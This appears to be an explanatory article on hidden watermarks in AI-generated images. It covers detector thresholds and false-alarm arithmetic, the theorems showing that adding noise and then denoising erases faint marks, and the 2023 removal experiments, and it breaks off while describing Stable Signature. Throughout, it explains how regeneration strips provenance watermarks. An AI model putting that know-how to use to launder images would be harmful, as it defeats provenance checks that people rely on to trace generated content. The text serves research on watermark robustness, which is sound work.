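# How hidden watermarks in AI-generated images fare when the image is regenerated by another model

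## What a hidden watermark is and what it means to regenerate an image

A hidden watermark is a signal in an image that people do not notice but a matching detector can read. Companies that run image generators add these marks so that someone who later sees a picture on a website or in a message can find out which system made it. *SynthID-Image* (Gowal, Bunel and colleagues, 2025) reports that SynthID, the watermark Google adds to its generators' output, had been applied to more than ten billion images and video frames. Companies also attach provenance records as metadata, using the C2PA standard, but software often strips metadata by accident. A watermark is part of the image itself, so stripping the metadata does not remove it.

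Regeneration means passing an image through a generative model that outputs a new image with similar content. The user may want a sharper copy, a different background or a smaller file. The new image can look much like the original but retain little or none of the watermark. How much survives depends on the kind of watermark, how thoroughly the model redraws the image and how strict the detector's test is.

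### How a detector reaches a verdict

Most watermarking systems have two parts. An encoder takes an image, usually with a payload (the string of bits that the watermark carries), and returns an almost identical image. A detector takes any image and returns either a string of bits or a single score. In most recent systems, both parts are neural networks trained together. Gowal and colleagues define the task as minimising the detector's errors on marked and unmarked images while keeping the visible difference between an image and its marked version below a limit ε. Raising ε makes the task easier because a visible mark is easy to make robust. The detector is also blind, meaning that it has only the image in question and not the original or the prompt.

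After an image has circulated online for a while, some bits will come out wrong, so detectors flag an image when the number of matching bits reaches a threshold, rather than requiring them all to match. *Invisible Image Watermarks Are Provably Removable Using Generative AI* (Zhao, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) uses a 32-bit payload and requires at least 23 bits to match.

How often would an unmarked image pass that test? It holds no message, so the usual assumption is that each bit the detector returns is a fair coin flip, which matches the payload half the time. The average unmarked image then scores 16. The chance of 23 or more is the number of ways to get 23, 24 and so on up to 32 matches, divided by all possible outcomes:

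[C(32,23) + C(32,24) + … + C(32,32)] / 2³² = 43,081,973 / 4,294,967,296 ≈ 1.003%

So about one unmarked image in a hundred passes by luck, slightly more than the 1% limit that Zhao and colleagues set. Requiring 25 matches lowers the rate to roughly one in a thousand, and requiring 27 lowers it to about one in 17,700. *VideoMarkBench* (2025), a benchmark for video watermarks, uses a threshold of 27 out of 32 for a target of one false alarm in 10,000. A 96-bit payload needs only 67 matches for the same target, a much smaller share, because the proportion of bits that match by chance varies less in a longer payload.

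| Payload | Highest false alarm rate allowed | Matches needed | Share of the payload |
|---|---|---|---|
| 32 bits | about 1 in 100 | 23 | 72% |
| 32 bits | 1 in 10,000 | 27 | 84% |
| 48 bits | 1 in 1,000,000 | 41 | 85% |
| 96 bits | 1 in 10,000 | 67 | 70% |

The 48-bit row comes from *The Stable Signature* (Fernandez, Couairon and colleagues, 2023), which sets a strict limit on false alarms because large platforms check so many images. A platform that receives a billion images a day and wrongly flags one in a hundred makes ten million false accusations daily. (The paper gives this example for forensic detectors, which look for traces of AI generation rather than a watermark, but the arithmetic is the same.) When marked items are rare, wrong flags can outnumber correct ones. *LLM Watermarking as Big Data Provenance* (2026), which deals with marks in text, gives the example of a million documents,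 0.1% of them marked. A detector that catches 90% of the marked documents, with a false alarm rate of 0.1%, produces about 900 correct flags and 999 wrong ones. At a false alarm rate of 1%, only about one flag in twelve would be correct. At one in a million, the expected number of wrong flags is one.

Tracing an image to a particular user is even harder, because the detector compares the reading with every user's payload, and each comparison could produce a match by chance. With a thousand users, Fernandez and colleagues had to raise their threshold from 41 to 44 matching bits to keep the same overall rate of false matches.

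All these figures depend on the coin-flip assumption, which trained detectors do not automatically satisfy. In the first version of Fernandez and colleagues' detector, one bit came out as 1 on about 95% of unmarked images. They added a correction that removes most of the bias and most of the correlation between bits, which brought the worst bit down to 68%. When they tested the corrected detector on 1.4 million unmarked photographs, the false alarm rate followed the formula closely and was slightly lower than predicted at the strictest thresholds. However, the thesis *Watermarking across Modalities for Content Tracing and Generative AI* (2025) reports an audio watermark for which the formula greatly underestimated the real rate.

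The threshold can instead be set by running the detector on many unmarked images and choosing the value at which only the chosen share is wrongly flagged as marked. The survey *Secure and Robust Watermarking for AI-generated Images* (2025) describes this procedure as standard, and it also works for detectors that return a score instead of bits. However, it requires many images. According to *Watermarks and Fingerprints as Soft Bindings for Content Provenance* (2026), a tester needs 3,688 independent unmarked sources without a single false alarm before the upper bound on the false-alarm rate drops below one in a thousand, whereas that benchmark had 85 images. If the true rate were exactly one in a thousand, a run of 3,688 without a false alarm would still occur about 2.5% of the time.

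### What the usual measures capture

Bit accuracy is the share of payload bits that the detector reads correctly, where 50% is chance. It is easy to compute, but the same bit accuracy can give very different detection rates, depending on the payload length and the detector's threshold. Suppose regeneration leaves a 32-bit mark with 75% bit accuracy and bit errors are independent. A detector that requires at least 23 matching bits still flags about 74% of the marked images, but one that requires 27 flags only about 15%. A 96-bit mark with the same bit accuracy and a threshold of 67 matches would be detected about 90% of the time.

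The detection rate at a fixed false alarm rate avoids this problem. The tester sets the share of unmarked images that may be wrongly flagged as marked, then reports the share of marked images that the detector catches. The benchmark *WAVES* (2024) uses a false alarm rate of 0.1%. It avoids the common summary measure AUROC, which averages performance over every possible threshold, because a high average can hide a poor detection rate at the strict thresholds a real service has to use. Results from different papers often cannot be compared directly because they use different measures. Of the six earlier evaluations listed in *WAVES*, three reported bit accuracy, two the detection rate at 1% false alarms, and one AUROC.

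Two further measures concern the picture. PSNR measures, in decibels, how closely two images match pixel by pixel, and a higher value means a closer match. For pixel values from 0 to 1, PSNR equals −10 · log₁₀(MSE), where MSE is the average squared difference between corresponding pixels. At 40 decibels the typical difference is 1% of the brightness range, and at 30 decibels it is about 3%.

Perturbation size is the distance between an image with its watermark and the same image without it. Zhao and colleagues measure it by squaring every pixel difference, adding the squares and taking the square root. For a given image size, this distance converts directly to the PSNR between the two versions. For a colour image of 512 by 512 pixels, a PSNR of 40 decibels corresponds to a perturbation of about 9, and 30 decibels to about 28.

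Neither number is enough to tell whether a person would see a difference. When Fernandez and colleagues trained their system to minimise pixel error, the PSNR rose, but the images were blurrier and their artefacts were easier to see. Gowal and colleagues use PSNR for rough comparisons between versions and rely on human raters for the final judgement. In their internal tests, raters see the marked and unmarked images side by side, and the team wants them to pick out the marked one no more than 50% of the time, give or take ten points. A PSNR also depends on which two images it compares. It may measure the change made by the mark or the change made by regeneration, and in the second case the reference may be the marked image or the unmarked one. In Fernandez and colleagues' tests, the choice between those two references changed the PSNR by 2 to 3 decibels.

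### How a generator makes a picture

Many current image generators combine an autoencoder with a diffusion model. As Lai, Song and colleagues (2025) explain in *The Principles of Diffusion Models*, an autoencoder consists of an encoder, which compresses an image into a much smaller code called the latent, and a decoder, which rebuilds the image from that code. The two are trained together on many images, with a penalty for differences between the original and the rebuilt image. Because the latent has less room than the image, some information is lost, and the autoencoder learns to keep whatever helps most in rebuilding typical pictures.

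Image generators commonly use a variational autoencoder. Its encoder turns an image into a small cloud of possible codes instead of one exact code, and training keeps these clouds close to a standard bell curve so that the decoder can produce a sensible image from any code in that region. Where the clouds of two different images overlap, a decoder trained to minimise squared error does best by returning an average of the two, so these networks tend to blur images.

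A diffusion model learns from damaged pictures. During training, a program takes a clean image x₀ and mixes it with random noise ε:

noisy image = a · x₀ + √(1 − a²) · ε

The number a sets the noise level, or how much random noise the mixture contains. Near 1 the picture is only a little grainy, and near 0 it is pure static. The network receives the mixture and its noise level and estimates the noise. After training on many images at every noise level, it can separate what looks like picture from what looks like static. To make a new image, the generator starts with static, has the network estimate the noise, removes some of it, and repeats, often for dozens of steps. The rough layout appears first and the detail later. A text prompt steers the estimates.

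Rombach, Blattmann and colleagues (2021), in *High-Resolution Image Synthesis with Latent Diffusion Models*, joined the two networks, and Stable Diffusion, a widely used open generator, follows their design. The diffusion model works entirely on latents, and the decoder turns the finished latent into pixels in a single pass. In the early versions of Stable Diffusion, the latent is eight times smaller along each side, so a picture of 512 by 512 pixels becomes a grid of 64 by 64. Rombach and colleagues wanted to save computation. They observed that most of the bits in a digital image describe details nobody can perceive, which a diffusion model working on raw pixels still has to process. The autoencoder discards those details first, and a hidden watermark is also meant to be imperceptible.

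### Three places for a mark

A post-hoc watermark is a faint pattern that a separate encoder network adds to the pixels of a finished image, usually adapting it to the picture's content. During training, engineers crop, compress or otherwise alter the marked images before passing them to the detector, so that both networks learn to cope with such damage. The method works on photographs and the output of any generator, so a company with many models can use one detector for all of them. Its weakness is that marking is an extra step, which anyone running an openly released generator on their own computer can skip.

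A decoder-based watermark closes that gap because there is no separate marking step to omit. The provider fine-tunes the generator's image decoder until every picture it produces contains a given payload, as in the Stable Signature method. The diffusion steps don't change. Because the payload is built into the decoder, a provider who wants to tell customers apart has to give each one a decoder with its own payload. Fine-tuning also keeps the new decoder's pictures close to what the old decoder would have produced from the same latent, so the watermark is a small change to the pixels, as with a post-hoc mark.

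A starting-noise watermark is added much earlier, to the random noise from which the diffusion model begins an image. Tree-Ring is the usual example. The model then generates the image as normal, and the mark influences how the picture takes shape. To find the mark, the detector converts the image back into a latent, runs the diffusion model backwards to estimate the starting noise (a process called inversion), and looks for the pattern there. This takes much more computation than reading a post-hoc mark. Perturbation size is also of little use here, because the same prompt with unmarked noise can give a visibly different picture, so there is no nearly identical unmarked image to compare with.

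*Provably Secure Diffusion Watermarking Against Removal Adversaries with Batched Detector Access* (2026) similarly groups watermarks by whether they are added after, during or before generation. Some methods don't fit neatly into any of these groups. *Learning to Watermark in the Latent Space of Generative Models* (2026) includes a method that adds the mark to the finished latent, just before the decoder turns it into pixels. *ONRW* (2026) starts with a finished image, estimates its starting noise, adds the mark to that noise and uses the diffusion model to generate the image again.

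### Altering pixels and drawing new ones

Compression and filters apply a fixed calculation to an image's existing pixels. A brightness filter scales each value, a blur averages neighbouring pixels, and JPEG compression rounds off fine variation block by block. The damage can be severe, but the calculation doesn't use any information about what lawns or faces look like.

Regeneration uses a model that has learned from many pictures what images look like. The model reduces the input to something less than the full image, such as a latent or a noisy copy, and then generates new pixels that fit. Given a photograph of a lawn, it returns a lawn in the same place and light, but part of the fine texture now comes from the grass in its training data. The result looks plausible to a viewer, but the model's training did not reward it for reproducing a faint pattern, such as a watermark, over the original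 grass.

The distinction between distortion and regeneration is less clear than this suggests, and researchers draw it differently. Zhao and colleagues count adding noise and then applying a classical denoising filter as regeneration. Lee and Cho (2026), in *Latent Watermarks under Generative Editing*, list one such filter as a distortion, along with two passes through learned compression networks. *WAVES* classifies an autoencoder pass as regeneration, as does the definition used here, because an autoencoder redraws the image from a code.

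The main forms are these:

- Noising and denoising. A program adds noise to the image or its latent, and a diffusion model removes it. The noise level controls how much the model must invent: a little noise leaves most of the picture in place, while full noise would leave nothing of it. A deterministic variant uses inversion to find the noise instead of adding it at random.
- An autoencoder pass. The encoder compresses the image and the decoder rebuilds it, with no diffusion in between. This happens as a by-product whenever someone loads a picture into an editor that works on latents and takes the whole decoded image as the result, even if the edit itself concerns one corner.
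- Learned compression. Here the autoencoder serves as a file format. The sender stores or transmits the code, and the receiver's decoder draws the picture from it.
- Upscaling. A model turns a small image into a large one. Going from 128 by 128 pixels to 512 by 512, as Fernandez and colleagues did in one of their tests, means producing sixteen pixels for every one in the input.
- Instruction-based editing. The user describes a change in words and the model redraws the picture accordingly, either as a whole or inside a region that the user marks. Lu, Zhou and colleagues (2024), in *Robust Watermarking Using Generative Priors Against Image Editing*, also include models that turn a still image into a video, to see whether the mark is still readable in the frames.
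- Repeated passes. The output of one regeneration becomes the input of the next. *WAVES* tests two and four rounds of noising and denoising under the name "rinsing", and Lee and Cho follow images through chains of up to five different edits.

Some people regenerate an image to remove its watermark. Zhao and colleagues study this case, with an adversary who has only the marked image and cannot query the detector. Many others regenerate images for other reasons and may not know there is a watermark. Lee and Cho restrict their benchmark to edits that don't target the watermark, such as swapping an object or changing the style, and find that detection can still fail. The detector cannot distinguish the two cases, because changing the background may put an image through much the same operations as deliberately removing the watermark.

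## Why adding noise and then denoising erases faint marks

Adding noise and then denoising had other uses before anyone tried it on watermarks. *SDEdit* (2021) used it for image editing. A user paints rough strokes, a program adds noise to them, and a diffusion model turns the result into a realistic picture. More noise makes the picture more realistic but less faithful to the strokes. *Diffusion Models for Adversarial Purification* (Nie, Guo and colleagues, 2022) used the same operation to protect image classifiers from adversarial perturbations, which are tiny changes that make a classifier mislabel an image. The method adds a little noise, uses a diffusion model to remove it, and passes the cleaned image to the classifier.

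A hidden watermark is a similarly small change, so the same cleaning can remove it. Zhao and colleagues, in a paper published at NeurIPS 2024, and Saberi, Sadasivan and colleagues, in *Robustness of AI-Image Detectors*, both found this in 2023. Each group ran experiments and proved a limit on how well any detector can do afterwards.

### Encode, add noise, denoise, decode

Zhao and colleagues start with a marked image x_w. An encoder φ turns it into a code, which for most current generators is the latent. (The encoder is optional. If φ leaves the image alone, the remaining steps work directly on pixels.) A program then adds an independent random number to every entry of the code, drawn from a bell curve with standard deviation σ. A diffusion model removes the noise, and a decoder turns the cleaned code into a picture. In one line, with A standing for the denoiser and decoder together and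 ε for standard random noise:

new image = A(φ(x_w) + σ · ε)

A diffusion model usually mixes the latent with noise ε as a · latent + √(1 − a²) · ε. Dividing this by a gives the noisy code, latent + σ · ε, where σ = √(1 − a²)/a. The noise in this code has a standard deviation of about 0.48 at a = 0.9 and about 1.73 at a = 0.5.

Nie and colleagues proved two results about using noise to remove adversarial perturbations. Adding more noise steadily shrinks the statistical gap between perturbed and clean images, but it also raises their upper limit on the distance between the cleaned picture and the original. They conclude that the best noise level is high enough to overwhelm the perturbation but low enough to preserve the subject of the picture. When the perturbation is small, this level is low.

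### Why the scene returns without the mark

The edge of a roof in a photograph runs through hundreds of pixels. The noise in each pixel is independent, so averaging along the edge cancels most of it. Averaging 400 pixels cuts the noise by a factor of 20. A denoiser can use this because it was trained on pictures full of edges and has learned which pixels tend to vary together.

A watermark spreads over many pixels, so a detector with the right pattern could average over them to find the mark despite the added noise. The denoiser doesn't have that pattern, so it removes most of a faint, unfamiliar texture as noise.

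*Generalization in diffusion models arises from geometry-adaptive harmonic representations* (2023) describes this more exactly. One of its experiments uses a denoiser trained on 100,000 face images. Given a noisy face, the network in effect splits the image into a set of patterns and shrinks each by its own factor. The patterns are ripples that follow the contours of that particular face and fill its smooth regions.

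To minimise the average squared error, a denoiser should multiply a pattern in the noisy image by s²/(s² + σ²), where s is the amount by which clean images typically vary along that pattern and σ is the standard deviation of the noise. The denoiser then keeps 99% of the pattern when s is ten times σ, as for a strong edge, but only 1% when s is a tenth of σ. A mark hidden in a pattern that hardly varies across clean images therefore loses nearly all its strength.

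A designer might keep the denoiser from removing the mark by hiding it where images vary a lot, but the denoiser then leaves the added noise there too, and the detector has to find the mark despite that noise. Because this masking doesn't depend on what the denoiser has learned, it can be used to prove that the process erases faint marks.

### How many marks any detector must miss

Suppose a detector wrongly flags a share e of unmarked images. Zhao and colleagues prove that, after the noise-and-denoise process, the share of marked images it misses is at least

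Φ(Φ⁻¹(1 − e) − LΔ/σ)

The symbols have these meanings:

- Φ(z) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below z, and Φ⁻¹ is its inverse. For example, Φ⁻¹(0.99) is 2.33, because 99% of the curve lies below 2.33.
- Δ is the maximum perturbation size.
- L is the factor by which the encoder stretches or shrinks the distance between the marked and unmarked image. The codes of the two images are at most LΔ apart. Without an encoder, L is 1.
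- σ is the standard deviation of the noise added to each entry of the code.

The proof begins with one image and its marked version. Before the noise, their codes are two points at most LΔ apart. The noise turns each point into a round cloud of possible codes, and the detector must decide which cloud a noisy code came from. The clouds have the same shape, so only the code's position along the line joining their centres helps tell them apart. This reduces the problem from thousands of dimensions to a single dimension, in which the detector must distinguish two bell curves of width σ whose centres are at most LΔ apart. Dividing by σ gives two standard bell curves with centres at most LΔ/σ apart.

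The Neyman–Pearson lemma gives the best possible test for telling two known distributions apart. Here, that test flags everything above a cut-off. To hold the false-alarm rate at e, the cut-off must be at Φ⁻¹(1 − e) on the unmarked curve. The formula above gives the share of the marked curve below that point.

No detector can do better on the finished picture than the best possible test does on the noisy code, because denoising and decoding use only that code. If one did, a tester could denoise and decode the noisy code, apply that detector, and beat the best possible test on the code, which is a contradiction. The same argument applies to any later processing of the code, so none of it can recover information that the noise destroyed.

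Zhao and colleagues took the curve from research on privacy. *Gaussian Differential Privacy* (2019) uses such trade-off curves to measure how well an observer could distinguish two versions of a dataset from a noisy result. As *A Statistical Viewpoint on Differential Privacy* (2024) explains, one number, the distance between the two bell curves, fully describes the protection that Gaussian noise provides. (The appendix to Zhao and colleagues' paper prints σ² in places where the theorem has σ. The theorem is right, since dividing by the standard deviation is what gives the curves a width of 1.)

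In the case Zhao and colleagues plot, L is 1 and σ is 1.16 times Δ, so LΔ/σ is 0.86. At a false alarm rate of 1%, the sum is 2.33 − 0.86 ≈ 1.46, and Φ(1.46) is about 0.93. Any possible detector therefore misses at least about 93% of the marked images. For a stronger mark, with LΔ/σ equal to 4, the sum is 2.33 − 4 = −1.67 and the minimum miss rate drops to about 5%. The theorem then allows a detector to catch about 95% of the marks, so it gives little reason to expect a strong mark to disappear.

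The floor also depends heavily on how strict the detector has to be:

| LΔ/σ | Minimum missed at 1% false alarms | At 0.1% | At one in a million |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.86 | 93% | 99% | over 99.9% |
| 2 | 63% | 86% | 99.7% |
| 3 | 25% | 54% | 96% |
| 4 | 5% | 18% | 77% |
| 6 | 0.01% | 0.2% | 11% |

A ratio of 4 works well for a tester who accepts one false alarm in a hundred. But a large platform that can accept only one in a million would miss at least 77% of the marks after the same regeneration.

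The theorem applies to a single image, but marks are easier to detect across a batch. If a detector receives k regenerated images and knows that either all or none carried a mark, the ratio grows by a factor of √k. With 25 images at a ratio of 0.86 each, the combined ratio is 4.3, and the minimum miss rate at 1% false alarms falls from 93% to about 2%. The theorem doesn't rule out this improvement, but a practical detector may not achieve it.

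### What happens to the picture

Anyone can erase a watermark by destroying the image, so Zhao and colleagues also prove a result about quality. Suppose a denoiser receives a noisy copy of the unmarked original and returns a picture within some distance ξ of that original, failing a share δ of the time. If it receives a noisy copy of the marked version instead, it still gets within ξ of the unmarked original, with a somewhat higher failure rate. Their simplified limit on the new failure rate is

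exp(L²Δ²/σ²) · √δ

Checking whether the output lies further than ξ from the original is a yes-or-no test on the noisy code, and the removal theorem limits how well any such test can separate the two clouds. The rate of bad outputs therefore can't differ much between marked and unmarked inputs. With a ratio of 0.86 and a failure rate of 0.1% on unmarked images, the simplified formula gives an upper limit of 6.6% on marked ones, and the paper's full formula lowers that to 1.3%. At a ratio of 4, the full formula's limit is 82%, so this guarantee, like the first, weakens as the ratio grows.

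The result implies that a denoiser that works well on unmarked images also works well on marked ones, but someone still has to find a denoiser that works well at the chosen noise level. With heavy noise, the distance ξ will be large because less of the picture is left for the denoiser to use. A better denoiser makes ξ smaller. As Saberi and colleagues point out, it also lets the user add more noise for the same picture quality, which raises the lower bound on the detector's errors. Faint watermarks therefore become easier to remove as image generation improves.

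### The same limit for whole collections of images

Saberi and colleagues compare two populations, all unmarked images and all images marked with a given key. They measure the gap between them with the Wasserstein distance, W. To picture it, match every unmarked image with a marked one, in whatever way makes the average distance within pairs as small as possible. That smallest average is W. After noising and denoising in pixel space, every detector satisfies

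share of marked images missed + share of unmarked images flagged ≥ 1 − erf(W / (2√2 · σ))

where erf is the error function, a rescaled version of Φ. The right-hand side equals 2Φ(−W/(2σ)). For noise added to latents, W becomes the distance between the two populations of latents.

Saberi and colleagues' proof uses the same main argument as Zhao and colleagues' proof, that the clouds overlap and later processing can't undo the overlap. It adds a step that averages over all the pairs. If W equals LΔ, Saberi and colleagues' limit is exactly the smallest sum of the two errors on Zhao and colleagues' curve. At a ratio of 0.86, that sum is 67%.

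This makes the population result weaker at the strict thresholds that matter in practice. A detector with 1% false alarms and a combined error of at least 67% must miss at least 66% of marked images, whereas Zhao and colleagues' theorem gives 93%. But Saberi and colleagues only need to limit the average size of the marks, not the size of each one.

Calculating W exactly takes a lot of computation, so Saberi and colleagues used the average distance between each image and its own marked version. This substitute can overstate W but never understate it, because W is based on the closest possible matching between unmarked and marked images, and pairing each image with its own marked version is only one such matching.

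### The experiments of 2023

Zhao and colleagues tested four post-hoc watermarks on 500 photographs of everyday scenes from the MS-COCO dataset and 500 images they generated with Stable Diffusion from users' prompts. DwtDctSvd, then Stable Diffusion's default, writes bits into blocks of a mathematically transformed brightness channel. RivaGAN uses a trained encoder and detector. SSL adjusts an image until an existing network's internal features encode the payload. StegaStamp uses a neural network trained on simulated damage. StegaStamp carried 96 bits and the others carried 32 each. With thresholds that allowed 1% false alarms, the detectors found every mark before the images were processed.

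Zhao and colleagues compared regeneration by a diffusion model and by two learned compression networks with five ordinary distortions: changes of brightness and contrast, JPEG compression, blur and plain noise. They ran each at several strengths and plotted the detection rate against picture quality. They report that regeneration removed more than 99% of the DwtDctSvd, RivaGAN and SSL marks, and damaged the pictures less than the ordinary distortions did for the same drop in detection. With the PSNR against the originals kept above 30 decibels, it still removed 98% of the RivaGAN marks. They give no error bars, but with 500 images in each set and nearly complete removal, sampling error could hardly change the result for those three marks.

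StegaStamp was the exception, because only the diffusion model removed it effectively, and doing so took substantial noise, which reduced picture quality. StegaStamp was also by far the most visible of the four marks. On the photographs, the PSNR between marked and unmarked versions was 28.5 decibels for StegaStamp, compared with 39.4 for DwtDctSvd, 40.6 for RivaGAN and 41.8 for SSL. A gap of 12 decibels means a perturbation about four times as large. If the encoder shrinks both marks equally, the theorem requires four times as much noise for the same floor. The result is consistent with this, although StegaStamp's training may also have helped the mark survive.

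Saberi and colleagues ran a smaller test with 100 images from ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, and a diffusion model that worked directly on pixels, at a resolution of 256 by 256. They varied t, the share of the model's full noising schedule that they applied. A t of 0 leaves the image unchanged, and a t of 1 turns it into static. They reported AUROC, the chance that a random marked image scores higher than a random unmarked one, where 0.5 is no better than guessing.

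| Watermark | Average perturbation size | AUROC at t = 0.1 | At t = 0.2 | At t = 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RivaGAN | 4.19 | 0.66 | 0.62 | 0.58 |
| DwtDctSvd | 5.54 | 0.56 | 0.56 | 0.56 |
| DwtDct | 5.59 | 0.55 | 0.54 | 0.54 |
| WatermarkDM | 7.26 | 0.88 | 0.64 | 0.57 |
| StegaStamp | 17.40 | 1.00 | 0.97 | 0.78 |
| Tree-Ring | 117.58 | 1.00 | 0.98 | 0.93 |

(DwtDct is a simpler relative of DwtDctSvd, and WatermarkDM is another neural network mark.)

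Larger marks survived better overall, as the theory predicts, although RivaGAN, the faintest of the six, did slightly better than DwtDct. With 100 marked and 100 unmarked images, AUROC has a standard error of about 0.04 when a detector performs at chance, so the small differences among the top three rows could easily be due to chance. The gap between those rows and StegaStamp is far too large for that.

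Regeneration also degraded the pictures. For most of the marks, the PSNR between the original and regenerated images was about 30 decibels at t = 0.1, 26 at t = 0.2 and 24 at t = 0.3. Saberi and colleagues note that the highest noise level may alter images too much for some uses. At this image size, 26 decibels corresponds to a distance of about 22, so regeneration had moved the RivaGAN images roughly five times as far as the watermark had.

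They also tried to repair the marks by blurring the regenerated images, compressing them as JPEGs or putting them through another round of noising and denoising. None of this helped much. StegaStamp's AUROC of 0.97 at t = 0.2 stayed within 0.01 after blurring or compression and dropped to 0.83 after the extra round. One would expect these results if the noise had destroyed the information.

### Where the guarantees run out

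The experiments removed far more than the theorems require. For a mark with a perturbation size of about 9 (40 decibels on a 512 by 512 image) to reach a ratio of 0.86 without an encoder, σ would have to be about 10 for every colour value, on a scale from 0 (black) to 1 (white). The average brightness of a 100 by 100 pixel patch would still be readable to within about 0.1, but all finer detail would be lost, and the result would no longer pass as the same picture.

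The guarantee almost disappears at lower noise levels. If the noise schedule Saberi and colleagues use to illustrate their bound has the usual thousand steps, the combined error for RivaGAN's watermark, which has a measured size of 4.19, must be at least about 0.2% at t = 0.2 and 5% at t = 0.3. Even so, the actual detector performed close to chance at both levels.

One reason for the gap is that the detector in Zhao and colleagues' proof is unrealistically strong. It has the exact original and the exact marked version, and only has to determine which of the two produced the noisy code. A real, blind detector has neither image. Its designers also trained it on other kinds of damage, and the denoiser discards information that is still available to the detector in the proof. When Zhao and colleagues plotted DwtDctSvd's real detector against their theoretical curve, it did worse than the curve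 requires. So regeneration succeeded in 2023 partly because of the detectors used at the time, and a better detector could find some of the marks they missed without contradicting either theorem.

Much also depends on L, which is hard to determine for a neural encoder. Zhao and colleagues expect L to be small because an encoder that keeps what is typical of natural images should discard most of an artificial pattern. In their simplified model, an encoder that keeps d out of n directions reduces the squared size of a random mark to d/n of its original value. Early versions of Stable Diffusion keep 16,384 numbers out of 786,432, so the mark would shrink to about a seventh of its size. They also measured real marks and found that the latents of marked and unmarked images were much closer together than the images themselves.

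Saberi and colleagues, who used a different autoencoder, found the opposite for several marks. RivaGAN's average distance rose from 4.19 in the image to 8.47 in the latent, and StegaStamp's from 17.40 to 118.17. The two sets of measurements don't necessarily conflict, because the scale of a latent is arbitrary and only the distance relative to the noise matters. But they do show that a perturbation's size in pixels isn't enough to predict whether a mark survives.

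A watermark designer could also exploit the encoder. Neural encoders react strongly to certain tiny changes, so the worst-case value of L may be far above 1. Zhao and colleagues acknowledge that a mark aligned with one of those changes would be harder to erase through that encoder. Such a mark would have no advantage against noise added directly to the pixels.

The proofs also require the noise to be random. They don't cover a deterministic variant that finds the noise by inversion, because each image then yields one fixed noisy code instead of a range of codes that could overlap with another image's. Zhao and colleagues' theorem doesn't strictly apply to an ordinary autoencoder pass either, because the amount of noise depends on the image, although such passes removed marks well in their tests. The output must also depend on the marked image only through the noisy code. If an editor pastes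 untouched parts of the original back into the result, a mark can survive in those parts.

The largest gap is for marks that change the image a lot. Tree-Ring's perturbation size of 117.58 corresponds to a PSNR of about 11.5 decibels, which makes the marked and unmarked images as different as two separate pictures of the same subject. With Δ that large, both floors are practically zero at any noise level that preserves the scene. In Zhao and colleagues' own test, Tree-Ring's detection rate after diffusion regeneration was still 100% for images made from photo captions and 99.8% for those made from users' prompts, though later benchmarks give conflicting results on its robustness.

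A floor near zero means only that these proofs don't rule out a mark's survival, not that the mark will survive. *Semantic Watermarking Reinvented* (2025) tested Tree-Ring and several newer starting-noise watermarks at increasing noise levels, using Zhao and colleagues' procedure, and detection fell steadily as the noise rose. Saberi and colleagues describe their bound as vacuous for Tree-Ring because W is large, but the 117.58 they measured is only an upper limit on W. The best matching between marked and unmarked pictures could be much closer than the one they used. Proving that no watermark can survive would take a different kind of argument.

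*On the Information-Theoretic Limits of Latent-Space Watermarking Through Pretrained Generators* (Jeon, Lee and Lim, 2026) studies marks placed in a generator's latent. It requires marked output to have exactly the same statistical distribution as ordinary output, rather than using perturbation size, and examines how many payload bits a detector with the secret key can still recover after someone regenerates the image with the same generator. Using a model with Gaussian variables, the paper calculates how this capacity declines with each further round of regeneration and how many rounds a payload of a given size can withstand. The model is much simpler than a real image generator, but the loss in it is gradual, so a mark might keep enough information for a yes-or-no verdict after it can no longer carry a user's full identifier.

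*Certifiably Robust Image Watermark* (2024), by contrast, defines a watermark with a proven minimum bit accuracy after any change to the image up to a chosen size R. For this guarantee to cover the regeneration in Saberi and colleagues' test at t = 0.2, R would have to be about 22 for a 256 by 256 image, several times the size of the faint marks.

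## Autoencoders, learned compression and upscaling

An autoencoder can also remove a watermark without any added noise, because it rebuilds the image from a compressed code and loses any detail the code leaves out. Image editors, compression formats and upscalers can lose detail in a similar way during ordinary use.

### What the code leaves out

The latent is too small to hold every detail of an image, so training favors the details that most reduce the error in the rebuilt image. Losing a faint watermark barely changes that error. With pixel values scaled from 0 to 1, an autoencoder that rebuilds images at a PSNR of 30 decibels has a mean squared error of 0.001. A watermark at 40 decibels adds a mean squared error of only 0.0001, a tenth as much. The training images also usually contain no watermarks, so the autoencoder isn't trained to reproduce them.

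Leaving out a large mark, or one that shapes the picture's content, changes the picture more. In Zhao and colleagues' tests, StegaStamp largely withstood both learned compression networks, and Tree-Ring did even better. Tree-Ring's detector found at least 99.4% of its marks, at a 1% false alarm rate, after either network had compressed the images at a middle setting.

### Why the noise theorem gives no guarantee

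Zhao and colleagues' theorem requires random noise. Without noise, σ is zero, so the ratio LΔ/σ is infinite unless L is also zero, and the minimum miss rate the theorem guarantees falls to zero.

The only exception is when the marked and unmarked images have exactly the same code. Learned codecs make this more likely because they round the entries of the code. A mark that moves an entry from 3.1 to 3.3 leaves no trace there, since both values round to 3, but a move from 3.4 to 3.6 changes the rounded value from 3 to 4. If a mark shifted every entry by 0.05, about one in twenty would cross a rounding boundary, or about 800 entries in a code of 16,384. The ideal detector in the proof needs only one changed entry. A real detector works only from the finished picture and may well fail, but the theorem doesn't show that it must.

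The noise that a variational autoencoder adds does not provide the same guarantee, because its amount depends on the image. Zhao and colleagues give the extreme example of an encoder that adds noise to the unmarked image but none to the marked one, so the presence or absence of noise reveals which image has the watermark. Adding a fixed amount of noise to the image or its code would restore the guarantee.

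### How Stable Signature puts a payload in the decoder

Stable Signature, the best-known decoder-based watermark, shows most clearly how an autoencoder can erase a mark. Fernandez and colleagues build it in two stages.

They start by training two networks together: an encoder that adds a 48-bit payload to photographs, and an extractor that will later read the payload. During training, a program crops or resizes some of the marked photographs and compresses about half of them as JPEGs before the extractor tries to read the bits. Afterwards they discard the encoder.

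Next they choose one payload and fine-tune a copy of the generator's image decoder to produce it. Call the original decoder D and the copy Dₘ. For each training image:

1. The generator's own encoder, E, turns the image into a latent, z.
2. Both decoders draw a picture from z, giving D(z) and Dₘ(z).
3. The extractor reads Dₘ(z), and the training program penalises wrong bits.
4. The program also penalises visible differences between Dₘ(z) and D(z), and adjusts Dₘ to reduce the two penalties together.

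This takes 100 rounds of four images each, or about a minute on one GPU. Dₘ then adds the same payload to every image it generates, mostly in textured areas where people are less likely to notice it.

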